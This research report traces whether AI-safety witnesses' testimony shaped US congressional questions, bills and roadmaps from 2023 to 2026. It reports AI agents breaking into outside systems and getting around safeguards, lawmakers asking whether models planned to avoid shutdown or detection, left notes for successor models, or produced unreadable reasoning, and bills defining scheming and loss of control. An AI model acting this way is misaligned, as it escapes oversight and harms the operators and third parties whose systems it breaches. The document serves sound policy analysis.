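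Toner responded to the companies' claim that the science was too immature for regulation. She said the companies were admitting that they did not know how to prevent massive harm, and were asking for trust while competing under intense commercial pressure. She proposed six measures, including third-party audits and clearer rules on liability. William Saunders thought that artificial general intelligence, AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work, could arrive in as little as three years. He said it could cause catastrophe by carrying out cyberattacks on its own or by helping people create new biological weapons. He had worked on OpenAI's team for controlling such systems, which no longer existed.

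Witnesses also took up senators' ideas. Saunders supported an independent oversight organisation and transparency requirements, and named Blumenthal and Hawley's framework as the model. Harris also praised the framework. If either senator calls for an oversight body at a later hearing, he is repeating his own proposal, even though two witnesses have endorsed it.

### September 2026: liability, China and unreadable reasoning

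The July 2026 breach of Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents dominated the "Rogue AI" hearing on 30 September. Press accounts quote or describe eight senators, whose interests divided only partly along party lines.

Hawley argued that AI agents are products, and that a company that makes one recklessly should be liable if it crashes a hospital's emergency room or shuts down a bank. "If you break it, you pay for it," he said, and asked why that should not simply be standard legal doctrine. LaCasse reported in *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability* that Hawley was unsure whether AI would lead to human extinction but deeply concerned about cyberattacks by AI agents. He also rejected the companies' request for an exemption from antitrust law and accused them of wanting to write the regulations themselves.

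Paul Ohm, the law professor on the panel, gave him a qualified yes. He said state negligence and product-liability law might already cover some of the damage, as might federal and state rules against unfair or deceptive practices. Criminal law was harder to apply, because hacking statutes usually require proof of human intent. He also urged Congress to consider strict liability for physical injury, death or damage to critical infrastructure, so that victims would not have to prove fault. That went further than Hawley's remarks, which had referred to products made "in a reckless kind of way". Ohm told Liu that without new legislation the courts would produce "a lot of confusing case law".

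Daniel Kokotajlo warned the subcommittee that if companies automate AI research, they will be putting AIs in charge of making the AIs that make other AIs, and people will depend on AI-written explanations of what is going on. He guessed there was about a 50% chance of this by the end of 2028. Marius Hobbhahn thought laboratories could have fully automated AI researchers within two years.

The senators debated this prospect largely in terms of China. Gary Peters, a Democrat, said policymakers were "between a rock and a hard place", because slowing development could put the United States at a disadvantage if China did not accept similar limits. Joni Ernst, a Republican, wanted to strengthen safeguards while continuing to develop the technology. "If we pause, we're not going to see China pause," she said. According to Roll Call, Rick Scott, also a Republican, said repeatedly that the Chinese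 Communist Party "wants to destroy our way of life" and that the United States had to stay competitive in AI.

Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, challenged their premise. He asked why a government that severely restricts the internet and social media would suddenly let rogue agents "go crazy" in an economy and society it controls so closely, and called the idea "this whole China hypothesis". His objection is a good answer to anyone who assumes that China would tolerate uncontrolled agents, but it is weaker against Peters and Ernst's worry about the pace of development, since a government can tightly control how people use AI and still build more capable models as fast as it can.

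Kokotajlo responded differently to the fear of falling behind. According to LaCasse's account of his recommendations, he argued that requiring American developers to devote fewer resources to improving AI could also slow China's progress at the frontier. Kokotajlo's published five-minute statement does not mention China, so he presumably made the point in answer to a question or in his written testimony.

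Gallego then asked Hobbhahn how far AI systems were from communicating in ways people could no longer clearly interpret. "Minus 12 months," Hobbhahn replied. He said that a year earlier, researchers studying an OpenAI model had seen reasoning that was not entirely in English and that people could not fully understand. When a senator asked how anyone could monitor or regulate such systems, Hobbhahn said researchers had no reliable technical solution. They could train other models to interpret the unfamiliar language, but he thought that would be "very brittle".

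The subcommittee's senior Democrat, Andy Kim, worried that companies might never report many incidents publicly, leaving policymakers unaware of how often they happen. He also saw a growing understanding that Congress could not rely on voluntary commitments. AI executives had signed some at the White House the day before. Chris Painter of METR called for more public disclosure of what frontier models can do and of incidents involving them, according to *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident* (Krishnan, 2026). The Republican Ashley Moody raised fraud and harm to children and, like Kim, was also interested in transparency and incident reporting.

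Kurt Gaudette of the cybersecurity firm Dragos said AI was "compressing time and lowering the barrier to entry" for attacks on industrial systems, though not necessarily creating new kinds of attack. He also said many small American utilities lacked the staff and money to monitor their networks. Jobs, a regular theme in 2023, came up mainly because Blumenthal used the hearing to promote an AI-testing bill that counts serious damage to labour markets as an AI incident.

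### Letters that came before the testimony

Members had been asking OpenAI detailed safety questions for almost two months before the hearing. On 3 August Andy Ogles and Delia Ramirez, the Republican chair and the senior Democrat on a House cybersecurity subcommittee, asked the company for a briefing on how its models had got around safeguards and why it had not noticed sooner (House Homeland Security Committee Democrats, *Ogles and Ramirez Request Briefing from OpenAI Following Serious AI Security Incident*, 2026).

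A week later House Democrats led by Greg Casar and Doris Matsui wrote to OpenAI and Anthropic, whose models had also broken into outside systems. Stanciuc (2026), in *House Democrats want answers from OpenAI and Anthropic*, reported 51 signatures, 29 on the OpenAI letter and 22 on the Anthropic letter. But everyone who signed the Anthropic letter also signed the OpenAI letter, so 29 Democrats signed in total. Stanciuc also reported that members wrote to Speaker Mike Johnson the same day to ask for hearings with the companies' chief executives and "independent experts".

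Rep. Casar's office (2026) published the letter to OpenAI, which contains 23 numbered questions. Many are standard after a security breach, such as when the company found out and whom it told. Others concern central problems in AI safety research. Members requested the models' reasoning traces, the written steps a model produces while working, and asked whether these showed a model planning to avoid detection or shutdown. They asked whether any model had left notes for later models to find, and which internal systems would let a model influence the training or safety testing of its successor. They also asked whether OpenAI would keep pursuing AI that could recursively improve itself before the company had new safeguards in place.

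The most technical question is in the Anthropic letter, which Rep. Casar's office (2026) also published. Anthropic had classified its incidents as operational failures, not alignment failures, because it said the models wrongly believed their internet access was simulated. The members objected that this conclusion seemed to rest on the models' written reasoning, and cited Anthropic's finding that such reasoning often omits what drives a model's behaviour. They asked whether the company had checked the models' internal activity or rerun the tests under changed conditions. Reporters quoted no question as technical from the Senate hearing seven weeks later.

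The members are unlikely to have learnt this from testimony, because no safety-affiliated witness had appeared in the sampled House hearings since Mark Beall in June 2025. The letters' footnotes cite newspapers and the companies' own reports. Someone with technical knowledge, perhaps an aide, a fellow or an outside researcher, probably helped draft the letters, but they name no adviser.

Both companies replied. On 2 September Rep. Casar's office (2026) announced that Casar had told OpenAI its response was "insufficient" because the company had not released the logs he had requested. According to his office's follow-up letter, OpenAI had referred him to investigations by METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. METR's findings thus reached a member of the House through a published report and a company's reply, about four weeks before METR's president testified in the Senate.

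In a letter to OpenAI dated 9 September (Senator Blumenthal's office, 2026), Blumenthal asked whether the company had restricted METR and Redwood's investigation and why the two groups had received data for only a limited period. He also asked about technical changes to a new model that might make its chain of thought, or written reasoning, harder to inspect. His footnotes cite METR's report and researchers' social media posts. Three weeks later, when Hobbhahn recommended preserving the chain of thought, at least one senator on the panel already knew the issue well.

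Hawley opened his own inquiry at the same time. *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach* (Kapko, 2026) dates Hawley's letter to 8 September, while *OpenAI Faces US Senate Probe into Hugging Face Hack* (Deccan Chronicle) dates it to 9 September. He asked OpenAI for internal communications and technical details by 1 October, the day after his hearing. He cited recent public warnings by AI researchers as evidence of existential risk. Jacob Coxon had just resigned from Anthropic in protest, and Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science there, had put the chance that AI could kill everyone within a decade at more than 10%. Hawley ended by asking, "Who is held liable when AI goes rogue?", so he had already settled on liability as the main theme of his hearing before Ohm testified.

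The Next Web's *A Republican senator is now investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident* counts 16 questions in Hawley's letter and argues that the letter made the pressure on OpenAI bipartisan. But the pressure was already bipartisan, because Ogles, also a Republican, had signed his request five weeks earlier. Hawley did have more power than Casar, because he could follow his letter with a hearing.

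At the September hearing, Kokotajlo complained that OpenAI had let METR investigate only one incident and had given it just six days on the premises. Blumenthal and Hawley already knew about the limits on the investigation, because both had written about them in their letters three weeks earlier. All three men could draw on METR's report and the news coverage of it. Some senators may have heard more at the private briefing planned for 16 September, where Stan expected Ajeya Cotra, who had investigated the breach, to speak. Safety organisations influenced what members asked in 2026, in the clearest cases by publishing their findings.

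### Later questions and the hearing of 2 December

Questions for the record ought to be the best evidence of what members were still thinking about after a hearing, but they are hard to obtain. Shontel Brown, an Ohio Democrat, sent some to Nicol Turner Lee after a House hearing on AI in September 2025. The official record, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Shaping Tomorrow* (2025), does not print these questions but lists them as possibly available on request. The printed volume for Hawley's 2026 hearing could easily take another year to appear.

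The same House subcommittee met again on 2 December 2026, nine weeks after the Senate hearing, to discuss AI and cyber incidents. Eric Burlison, a Missouri Republican, wanted to know where existing laws were inadequate "before we start writing new ones", according to White's *US House subcommittee weighs AI policy options amid growing cyber incidents*. He was also concerned about what AI companies do with personal data. The chair, Nancy Mace, suggested that private organisations might need to lead on security. Rep. Shontel Brown asked about President Trump's involvement in a scandal over the chip maker Nvidia and called for stronger federal oversight, according to *Brown in AI Hearing* (2026), a press release from her office that also called for protections for workers.

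The witnesses gave Burlison several answers. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, who had also testified in March 2024, pointed to the Federal Trade Commission's existing powers. But he accepted that a duty to reduce grave risks might be needed if current law gave developers too little reason to avoid catastrophic harm. Nicholas Leiserson of the Institute for Security and Technology said that gaps in reporting rules could keep regulators from learning of incidents. Sam Rubin of the security company Palo Alto Networks wanted defenders to use AI more.

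Morgan Plummer of Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, came closest to the safety researchers' position. Plummer favoured mandatory testing, incident reports and independent evaluations, and said evaluators needed enough access to check safeguards and monitor the pace of development inside the laboratories. Hobbhahn had asked for much the same on 30 September. Plummer is a borderline case under the narrow rule for counting safety witnesses, because Americans for Responsible Innovation works on AI policy more broadly. Even if Plummer counts, the agreement between the two witnesses does not show that any member took up the recommendation.

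No member quoted in these accounts repeated a distinctive idea from September. Burlison's question about existing law, which Ohm had addressed, came closest, but members who are sceptical of regulation often ask it. Much uptake in a different chamber after only nine weeks would also be surprising. The table therefore covers the longer record and ideas specific enough to trace.

| Idea | Witness | Members' earlier use | Later use by members | Result |
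|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Rogue" AI | Bengio, July 2023 | Unclear | Blumenthal and Hawley, September 2026 | Too common a term |
| Mandatory kill switch | Russell, July 2023 | Unclear | None found | No uptake found |
| Third-party audits | Toner and Saunders, September 2024 | Similar idea in the senators' framework | Blumenthal, September 2026 | Doubtful |
| Clearer liability | Toner, September 2024 | Hawley, January 2024 | Hawley, September 2026 | Fails |
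| Readable chain of thought | Hobbhahn, September 2026 | Blumenthal, earlier that month | None found | Fails |
| Less computing power for AI research | Kokotajlo, September 2026 | None found | None found | Too early to tell |

From what is known of the senators' earlier remarks, the timing is consistent with their having picked up "rogue" from the testimony, but the word was already in wide use. In June 2025 Raja Krishnamoorthi, then the senior Democrat on the House China committee, played a clip from *The Matrix* and described a "rogue AI army" that had broken loose from human control, according to the hearing transcript (U.S. House of Representatives, 2025). At the same hearing the Republican Nathaniel Moran asked about strategic surprise from automated AI research, and the blogger Zvi singled out his question for praise in *Congress Asks Better Questions*. By August 2026 the word was in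 headlines such as Reuters' *US House Democrats press Anthropic, OpenAI about rogue AI agents* (2026).

Of the witnesses' recommendations, third-party auditing is the most likely to have influenced what a member later asked for. Toner and Saunders both recommended it in their 2024 testimony before Blumenthal, and two years later he wrote in a letter that OpenAI's conduct showed the need for "mandatory independent auditing". But his framework had included an independent oversight body before they testified, and OpenAI's limits on METR and Redwood had just given him another reason to want auditors with more power. The testimony may have contributed, but nothing in the letter indicates that it did.

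Hawley's questions on liability predate the witnesses. At a Senate hearing in January 2024, he asked why technology companies should be "insulated from accountability", according to his office's *Hawley Calls Out Big Tech Greed* (2024). He and Senator Dick Durbin later introduced a bill to classify AI systems as products (Senator Hawley's office, *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims*). He was also interested in safety before the Hugging Face breach, having published an article in June 2026 on the need to control AI (Hawley, 2026, in *Hawley Op-Ed*).

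Kokotajlo's proposal will be the easiest to trace. He cited recent estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic each use around half of their computing power for AI research and development, and suggested cutting that share to, for example, 10%. Few people would arrive at that target by chance, so if Hawley or Kim starts pressing companies to make such a cut, his testimony will be a plausible source.

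## Whether witnesses' proposals appear in bills

The text of a bill is better evidence of influence than a question, because it has a date and commits its sponsors to exact words. Six bills and frameworks from 2023 to 2026 deal with dangers that witnesses had described to Congress. There is weak evidence that testimony affected the text of four of them, and no evidence for the other two. Stronger evidence is lacking mostly because the proposals that reached a bill usually had several advocates, and sponsors seldom said where they had found the proposals.

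### How to trace a proposal

To trace a proposal, a researcher first lists what each witness asked Congress to do, leaving out general warnings, and then looks for a provision that would do the same thing. Matching wording isn't enough, because people use the same phrase for different things. Dates rule out some cases. A hearing can't have inspired a bill that a senator announced the day before, although the witness's written statement may have reached the senator's staff earlier. The researcher also checks whether companies, advocacy groups or other members had already proposed the idea, and whether any sponsor has credited the testimony.

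The evidence that a witness influenced a bill is strong if a provision is distinctive, the witness proposed it first and a sponsor credits the testimony. It is weak if the dates and content fit but the idea had other likely sources. There is no evidence of influence if the bill came before the proposal or doesn't contain it.

Hawley and Durbin's AI LEAD Act, a bill on harm from chatbots, comes closer to the top grade than any of the six. It would classify AI systems as products, so that people could bring product-liability claims against the companies that make them. According to JD Supra's *Emerging Legal Challenges*, the senators introduced it "based off the testimony" at a Senate Judiciary Committee hearing on chatbots in September 2025. But this claim comes from legal commentators, not the sponsors, and Hawley had been calling for AI companies to be liable since 2023.

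### Licences for powerful models

Blumenthal and Hawley announced their framework for AI legislation on 8 September 2023, according to Inside Privacy's *Senators Release Bipartisan Framework for AI Legislation*. The framework would have required companies to register with an independent oversight body if they developed sophisticated general-purpose models, such as GPT-4, or models for high-risk uses such as facial recognition. To get a licence, a company would have needed programmes for risk management, pre-release testing, data governance and incident reporting. The text published by Blumenthal's office also gave the body power to audit applicants.

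At the 16 May hearing, Altman had proposed licences for the most capable models, and Marcus had proposed a safety review before wide release. In July Amodei asked for a system of testing and auditing new models. The framework included a version of each idea less than four months after the May hearing. But the senators did not adopt Altman's suggested threshold, the ability to create novel biological agents, and they extended licensing well beyond catastrophic risk by including facial recognition.

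Licensing had supporters at other hearings too. In June 2023 the executive director of CSET told the House Science Committee that the country might need a new agency to license AI software, and CSET quoted him in its response to the framework. CSET has an interest in pointing out that senators agree with it, but his testimony shows that Altman was not the only possible source of the idea.

The sponsors gave witnesses some credit. In *Senator Blumenthal Week In Review* (2023), the senator's office wrote that the framework followed hearings with "industry and academic leaders" and named Altman, Amodei and Brad Smith, the president of Microsoft, but not Marcus, Russell or Bengio. Smith did not testify until 12 September, four days after the announcement, so any influence he had on the framework was in private. Blumenthal opened that hearing by mentioning his conversations with "leaders in the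 industry, like Mr. Smith" (*Blumenthal Delivers Opening Statement at Hearing on Legislating Artificial Intelligence*).

The framework omits the most distinctive proposals from the two researchers on the July panel: Russell's for a mandatory kill switch and Bengio's for research into defences against rogue AIs. It does contain the phrase "safety brakes", but this refers to telling people when AI is making a decision about them and giving them a right to human review.

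The provision requiring the oversight body to report on AI's effects on employment probably came from Senator Blumenthal. On 12 September, he recalled that in May he had asked Altman about his greatest fear and told Altman that his own nightmare was mass unemployment. A researcher who compared only the witnesses' words with the framework could easily credit Altman with the idea.

The evidence that witnesses' proposals appear in bills is therefore weak, and it is stronger for Altman, an industry witness, than for anyone from a safety organisation. Blumenthal hoped to present legislation by the end of 2023, but in July 2025 Senator Hawley's office still called the proposal a "framework" from the previous Congress. WIRED's *Senators Want ChatGPT-Level AI to Require a Government License* (2023) reported that the senators also meant it to influence other bills. Parts of it reappeared in Hawley's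 later bills on liability and testing, but the licences did not. The testing bill only asks the Energy Department to recommend possible licensing requirements.

### Protection for whistleblowers

Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025, eight months after Toner and Saunders testified. It would prohibit AI companies from punishing staff who report security flaws or serious dangers to public safety. Employees could complain to the Labor Department and, if that failed, go to court.

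Toner's six recommendations included stronger protection for whistleblowers, and Saunders also wanted employees to be able to warn the government safely. Hawley, the ranking member at their hearing, co-sponsored Grassley's bill. The bill's timing and content are both consistent with a link to their testimony.

But the idea was already public. In June 2024 Saunders, Kokotajlo and other current and former AI lab staff had signed an open letter asking AI companies not to retaliate against employees who raised concerns. Grassley wrote to OpenAI that August, a month before the hearing, about agreements that might stop its staff from speaking to regulators. He had also championed whistleblowers in other fields for decades. The insiders may well have influenced him, but he was already working on the problem before they testified, so the evidence that their testimony influenced him is weak.

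The bill does not appear to have become law. Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026), which is selective, listed only one enacted law in February 2026, the Take It Down Act. In June, House members of both parties released a 269-page draft of a broader law, the Great American AI Act, which has its own whistleblower protections (Samp, Tobey and colleagues, *Unpacking the Great American AI Act*, 2026). The draft would also require frontier AI developers to undergo third-party audits, which Toner and Saunders had both recommended. It would override some state AI laws, so a member could support it for reasons largely unrelated to safety.

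### Testing by the Energy Department

Hawley and Blumenthal introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* in the Senate on 29 September 2025. Of the six measures, it uses the most language from AI safety research. It would give the Energy Department 90 days to set up a programme for testing AI systems trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, a threshold that only very large models reach. Developers would have to take part and, on request, hand over their code, training data and model weights (the numbers a model learns in training). Anyone who refused would face a fine of at least $1 million a day and could not release the system.

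The department would estimate how likely each system was to cause an "adverse AI incident". The definition covers loss of control, use as a weapon by an adversary, threats to critical infrastructure and "scheming", in which a system deceives the people who design or operate it. It also covers serious damage to civil liberties, economic competition and labour markets, which are the senators' own long-standing concerns.

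The bill lists seven kinds of behaviour that count as loss of control, and any one of them is enough. Some are what safety researchers usually mean by the term, such as resisting shutdown or pursuing goals that the operators did not intend. Others are much broader. One covers a system that "behaves contrary to its instruction", which, read literally, would include a chatbot that writes 300 words when asked for 200. Only unpredictable behaviour has to be harmful to humanity to count. The programme could therefore report many incidents without showing how close any system had come to catastrophe.

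The bill bans release unless the developer takes part in the programme and supplies information, but it does not require the system to pass the tests. This is much less strict than the drug-style approval Marcus had proposed or the licences in the senators' own framework. The tests would mainly inform Congress. Within 360 days the energy secretary would have to recommend a permanent system of oversight. The department would also have to propose ways of managing superintelligence if it seemed likely to arise, "including potential nationalization". The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

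Mark Beall's request to the House select committee on China three months earlier most closely matches the Senate bill. He asked for a classified programme to test for loss of control and use as a weapon, and the bill provides for classified testing and covers both risks. No other proposal from a safety-affiliated witness in the two samples matches a later bill as closely.

However, Beall testified in the House, and neither Hawley nor Blumenthal is known to have credited him. His organisation lobbies Congress, so it could have taken the same idea directly to Senate offices. Testing before release was already in the 2023 framework, and there was also a precedent for choosing the Department of Energy. AGORA's *Department of Energy AI Act*, an entry in a database of AI laws, describes a now-defunct bill of July 2024 that would have required the department to evaluate AI risks as part of a programme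 costing $2.4 billion a year.

The word "scheming" is another reason for caution. Hobbhahn, whose organisation studies scheming, warned Hawley's subcommittee in September 2026 that AI agents could become "competent schemers", according to LaCasse. But the bill had defined scheming a year before he testified, so its drafters must have taken the term from elsewhere, perhaps from published research or an adviser.

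Americans for Responsible Innovation welcomed the bill as bipartisan support for "rules of the road". MacKenzie's statement for the group, in *Sen. Hawley Introduces AI Oversight Legislation*, did not mention testimony. FedScoop's *Energy Department would host AI risk program under Senate bill* contrasted the bill with President Trump's move away from his predecessor's emphasis on safety. The evidence that testimony influenced the bill is weak.

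The Senate sent the bill to its Commerce Committee, whose chair, Ted Cruz, had been hostile to testing requirements a few months earlier. The bill-tracking site wtfvote.us lists no later action. In September 2026, Hawley and Blumenthal pressed congressional leaders for a vote on their AI bill (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*).

### A liability bill announced before the hearing

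Hawley outlined his bill on AI agents on 29 September 2026, the day before his subcommittee heard Ohm, Hobbhahn, Painter and Kokotajlo. According to Roll Call, the bill would make companies liable for reckless design and users liable for reckless deployment, and make clear that criminal penalties for hacking apply to both.

On 1 October Hawley and Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, announced the bill as the AI Agent Accountability Act in a press release carried by Targeted News Service. Reports differ on whether they had formally introduced it. Graham (2026) wrote that day in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* that they had, while LaCasse wrote a day later that they planned to introduce it.

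According to a Taiwanese news report, *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026), the bill would amend the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking. Operators would face criminal and civil liability if they knew that their agents would recklessly cause damage by hacking. Developers would face both if they failed to take reasonable precautions and knew, or should have known, that their agents could hack. The US attorney general and state attorneys general could bring cases. Murphy said executives might go to prison.

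The four witnesses asked for much more than this:

| Witness | Main requests to Congress | In the Hawley–Murphy bill? |
|---|---|---|
| Ohm | Right for consumers to sue under the anti-hacking law; liability without proof of fault for death, serious injury or damage to critical infrastructure; a general privacy law | Partly: civil liability for hacking, but only with proof of fault |
| Hobbhahn | Independent evaluators with employee-level access; monitoring and control of agents; readable reasoning logs | No |
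| Painter | More public disclosure of capabilities and incidents | No |
| Kokotajlo | Disclosure of incident logs and of how companies divide their computing power; less computing power for automating AI research | No |

Press summaries don't show whether the senators changed the text after the hearing. The bill was described on 29 September as making developers liable for "reckless" design, but by 2 October as making them liable if they failed to take reasonable precautions against a danger they should have known about. The later description is closer to negligence, which is usually easier to prove than recklessness. Ohm wanted companies to be liable for some injuries without any proof of fault, so a change from recklessness toward negligence would fit his advice.

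But the difference may only reflect how journalists described the bill. 葉 also reported Hobbhahn's "minus 12 months" remark about unreadable AI communication as a forecast for the next 12 months, so 葉's account of the legal test may not be exact either. Only comparing the drafts would show whether anyone rewrote the developer clause that week.

Liability for AI agents was not a new idea by then. Toner had asked for clearer liability rules in 2024. A year before the hearing, Americans for Responsible Innovation's *AI Liability Report* (2025) compared ways of dealing with harm from autonomous AI. In August 2026, after the Hugging Face breach, Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) said liability could be one of the strongest incentives to prevent harm. Ohm may have helped Hawley's staff before he testified, but nobody has said so, and there is no evidence that testimony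 influenced the bill.

Two more Democratic proposals appeared on 7 October, a week after the hearing. Representative Lori Trahan's CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers, according to *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026). The senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee released a framework on "catastrophic" AI risks, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*. Trahan's aim is close to Ohm's proposal for a right to sue, but a week is very little time to draft a bill in response to testimony, and Trahan sits in the House.

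### The kill switch and the superintelligence ban

Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, proposed the AI Kill Switch Act in July 2026. The bill would require companies to be able to shut down, throttle or suspend their models, and would let the federal government order them to do so. Companies would also have to report certain incidents to the Department of Homeland Security and keep evidence for investigators, including model weights, according to *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI kill switch bill*, from Lieu's office.

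Press reports of 23 July connected the bill to the Hugging Face breach. *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled after hack by rogue model* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) linked them in its headline, and Reuters' *White House monitors OpenAI's 'rogue' AI incident, lawmakers propose 'kill switch'* (2026) covered the two together. Lieu cited the continuing break-ins as a reason to pass the bill quickly.

Yet the bill also resembles the kill switch that Russell had requested in July 2023. By then, OpenAI's agents had broken into other computers, which was one of the things he wanted the switch for. No member is known to have followed up his proposal in a later question, so counting only questions would miss the connection.

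The link between Russell's testimony and the kill switch bill is still weak. Many other people had called for AI kill switches before the bill was introduced, and a Californian bill that the governor vetoed in 2024 would have required developers to be able to shut down their largest models. Lieu, one of the sponsors, had signed the extinction statement in May 2023, two months before Russell testified. Moran, another sponsor, had heard Beall testify in June 2025. Beall's organisation, the AI Policy Network, later endorsed the bill, as did Americans for Responsible Innovation, ControlAI and the Alliance for Secure AI. These groups could influence the sponsors outside hearings.

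The breach probably explains the timing of Lieu and Moran's bill better than any testimony does. Russell's proposal had been available since 2023, but the bill appeared within days of OpenAI's disclosure. At the same time, six House members proposed another bill that would require independent auditors accredited by the Commerce Department to check the security of the most powerful models. On 6 August Lieu said Congress had to pass the kill switch bill by the end of the year, according to *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year* (2026) on his office's website.

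Senator Bernie Sanders unveiled the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 23 September 2026. *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (Barrett, 2026) reported that it would permanently outlaw superintelligent AI and create a cabinet department to police the industry. Kokotajlo warned the Senate about a race to superintelligence a week later, so his warning can't have been the source of the bill. Beall had raised the subject in 2025, but he asked for testing and stronger American competition with China, not a ban.

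Sanders had another source of advice, a private briefing on AI dangers, reported by Stan, that he arranged for senators. It was scheduled for one week before he presented the bill. The proposal for a new cabinet department was probably well under way by then, but the briefing suggests that Sanders was already in touch with people who worried about superintelligence. Safety advocates may have had a good deal of influence on this bill, but there is no evidence that any of it came from testimony at a hearing.

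The table gives the six results in order of date.

| Measure | Announced or introduced | Closest testimony | Evidence of influence | Status, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blumenthal–Hawley framework | 8 September 2023 | Altman, Marcus and Amodei, 2023 | Weak | Never became a single bill |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act | May 2025 | Toner and Saunders, 2024 | Weak | No passage reported |
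| AI Risk Evaluation Act | 29 September 2025 | Beall, 2025 | Weak | Referred to committee; no vote reported |
| AI Kill Switch Act | July 2026 | Russell, 2023 | Weak | No passage reported |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | 23 September 2026 | None | None | Not law |
| AI Agent Accountability Act | 29 September 2026 | Ohm, 2026 | None | No passage reported |

Early that autumn, IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* described the chance of Congress passing AI safety legislation before the November election as remote. Bills that have not become law when the 119th Congress ends in January 2027 will lapse, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

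### Proposals that no bill took up

None of the six measures would limit the share of computing power that companies spend on automating AI research, as Kokotajlo recommended. The Energy Department bill comes closest. It would require a report on whether AI systems can develop other AI systems, and proposals for monitoring the use of AI hardware and cloud computing, but it predates Kokotajlo's testimony by a year.

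Hobbhahn's request for evaluators with employee-level access also has no direct match in the bills. The Energy Department bill calls for independent third-party assessments "to the extent feasible", and the House proposals would require audits. Hobbhahn recommended this access because an auditor who inspects a finished model learns less than someone who works alongside its developers and can test it during training.

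He also proposed keeping AI reasoning readable, but a company could obey both the Energy Department bill and the kill switch bill and still train a model whose reasoning nobody could understand. The first would let the department demand a model's code, data and weights, and "other aspects" of the system, which might include its reasoning logs. The second would make companies preserve telemetry (automatic records of what a system did) after an incident.

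The bill only partly takes up Bengio's proposal for research on defences against rogue AIs. It would require the Energy Department to develop "containment protocols" and contingency plans from its test results, which is useful but much less than a research programme on how to stop a hostile system.

Most of the proposals that reached a bill, such as audits, liability, testing and whistleblower protection, also had support from people outside AI safety. They are familiar from other industries, so a member can explain them without first persuading colleagues that AI might escape human control. The more specialised requests would have been better evidence of influence if they had reached a bill, because few others were making them. Several of these requests are also very recent, and Congress had barely two months to act on them between the September hearing and early December, with an election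 in between.

Automated AI research may be the first of these subjects to get its own bill. Sanders's bill to pause advanced AI development would presumably stop much of that research. Its House sponsor, Greg Casar, wants the next Congress to consider a narrower ban on AI that builds better AI, the magazine *Reason* reported in November 2026. If Casar introduces such a ban, the idea would not necessarily have come from Kokotajlo's testimony, because Casar and other House Democrats questioned OpenAI about self-improving AI in August, seven weeks before Kokotajlo testified.

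## Committee reports, roadmaps and defence bill language

A committee report or policy paper needs much less agreement than a law. One committee can adopt a report, and a few senators can publish a roadmap, without the agreement of the other chamber or the president. A safety witness's idea could therefore appear in such a document years before it had the votes to pass as a bill. Reports and roadmaps also often list the people consulted, which sponsors of bills seldom disclose.

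Report language is not law, but it can have practical force because agencies depend on the same committees for next year's money and powers. Congress sometimes makes the obligation explicit. In an explanatory statement (a text that negotiators publish with a final bill) on intelligence programmes, it wrote that the executive branch "shall comply with" all direction in a Senate Intelligence Committee report.

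### The Senate roadmap of May 2024

The four senators who hosted the AI Insight Forums published their roadmap as the Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group. In the introduction, they listed "the threat of potential doomsday scenarios" among the concerns that had brought them together, but they did not repeat the phrase in their recommendations. The eighth forum covered a subject that Schumer had announced as "guarding against doomsday scenarios", but it was titled "Safeguarding Against AI Risks".

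The recommendations on risk take up about a page and a half, compared with more than four pages for those on funding and innovation. The senators encouraged companies to test their systems in detail and not to release any "that cannot meet industry standards", which leaves industry to set the standard. They asked committees to consider rules based on what a system can do, covering short-, medium- and long-term risks, and to work out when the government should require testing before release. Nearly every recommendation is for a committee to consider, explore or develop something, so a committee could follow the advice without requiring anything of companies.

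Two passages deal with artificial general intelligence (AGI). One supports the intelligence agencies' monitoring of adversaries' progress towards it. In the other, the senators note that people disagree about what AGI is and ask committees to define it, "characterize both the likelihood of AGI development and the magnitude of the risks", and then base a policy on that assessment. This is close to what safety researchers want Congress to do, but it was one item on a list that also covered space debris, and it does not seem to have been a priority.

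The senators also recommended creating a way to decide when an AI system would be so dangerous in an adversary's hands that the government should classify it. Their model was the Energy Department's treatment of "Restricted Data", the legal category for nuclear weapons secrets. The senators took the power of future systems seriously, but this recommendation addresses theft by an adversary, not loss of control.

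Russell and Bengio both attended the eighth forum, and their earlier Senate testimony gives a rough idea of what they wanted. The roadmap includes neither Russell's proposed kill switch nor Bengio's proposed research programme on defences against rogue AIs, but it calls for legislation to support research on the risks of AI capabilities, which could cover some of Bengio's idea. It also supports auditing standards and funding for the US AI Safety Institute, the government's testing body. Like the Blumenthal–Hawley framework, the roadmap is closer to Amodei's requests for testing and auditing than to the two researchers' most distinctive requests.

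The senators did credit outside experts, introducing their advice on risk as a response to "the insights provided by experts at the forums". This links the advice to the forums but not to any hearing. Because the senators credited the experts as a group, we can't tell whether Russell, Bourgon or one of the executives was persuasive. Guests at the eighth forum had disagreed about the risk, with several putting the probability of doom at zero, so a request that committees estimate it for themselves is about what one would expect.

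The senators cited official commissions for more specific recommendations. Their best-known figure, at least $32 billion a year for non-defence AI research and development, came from the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence. They also referred committees to that commission and to one on biotechnology for ways to prevent AI-enhanced bioweapons. Senators can cite a figure and an official author from a commission's final report, but not from a two-hour discussion among 17 people.

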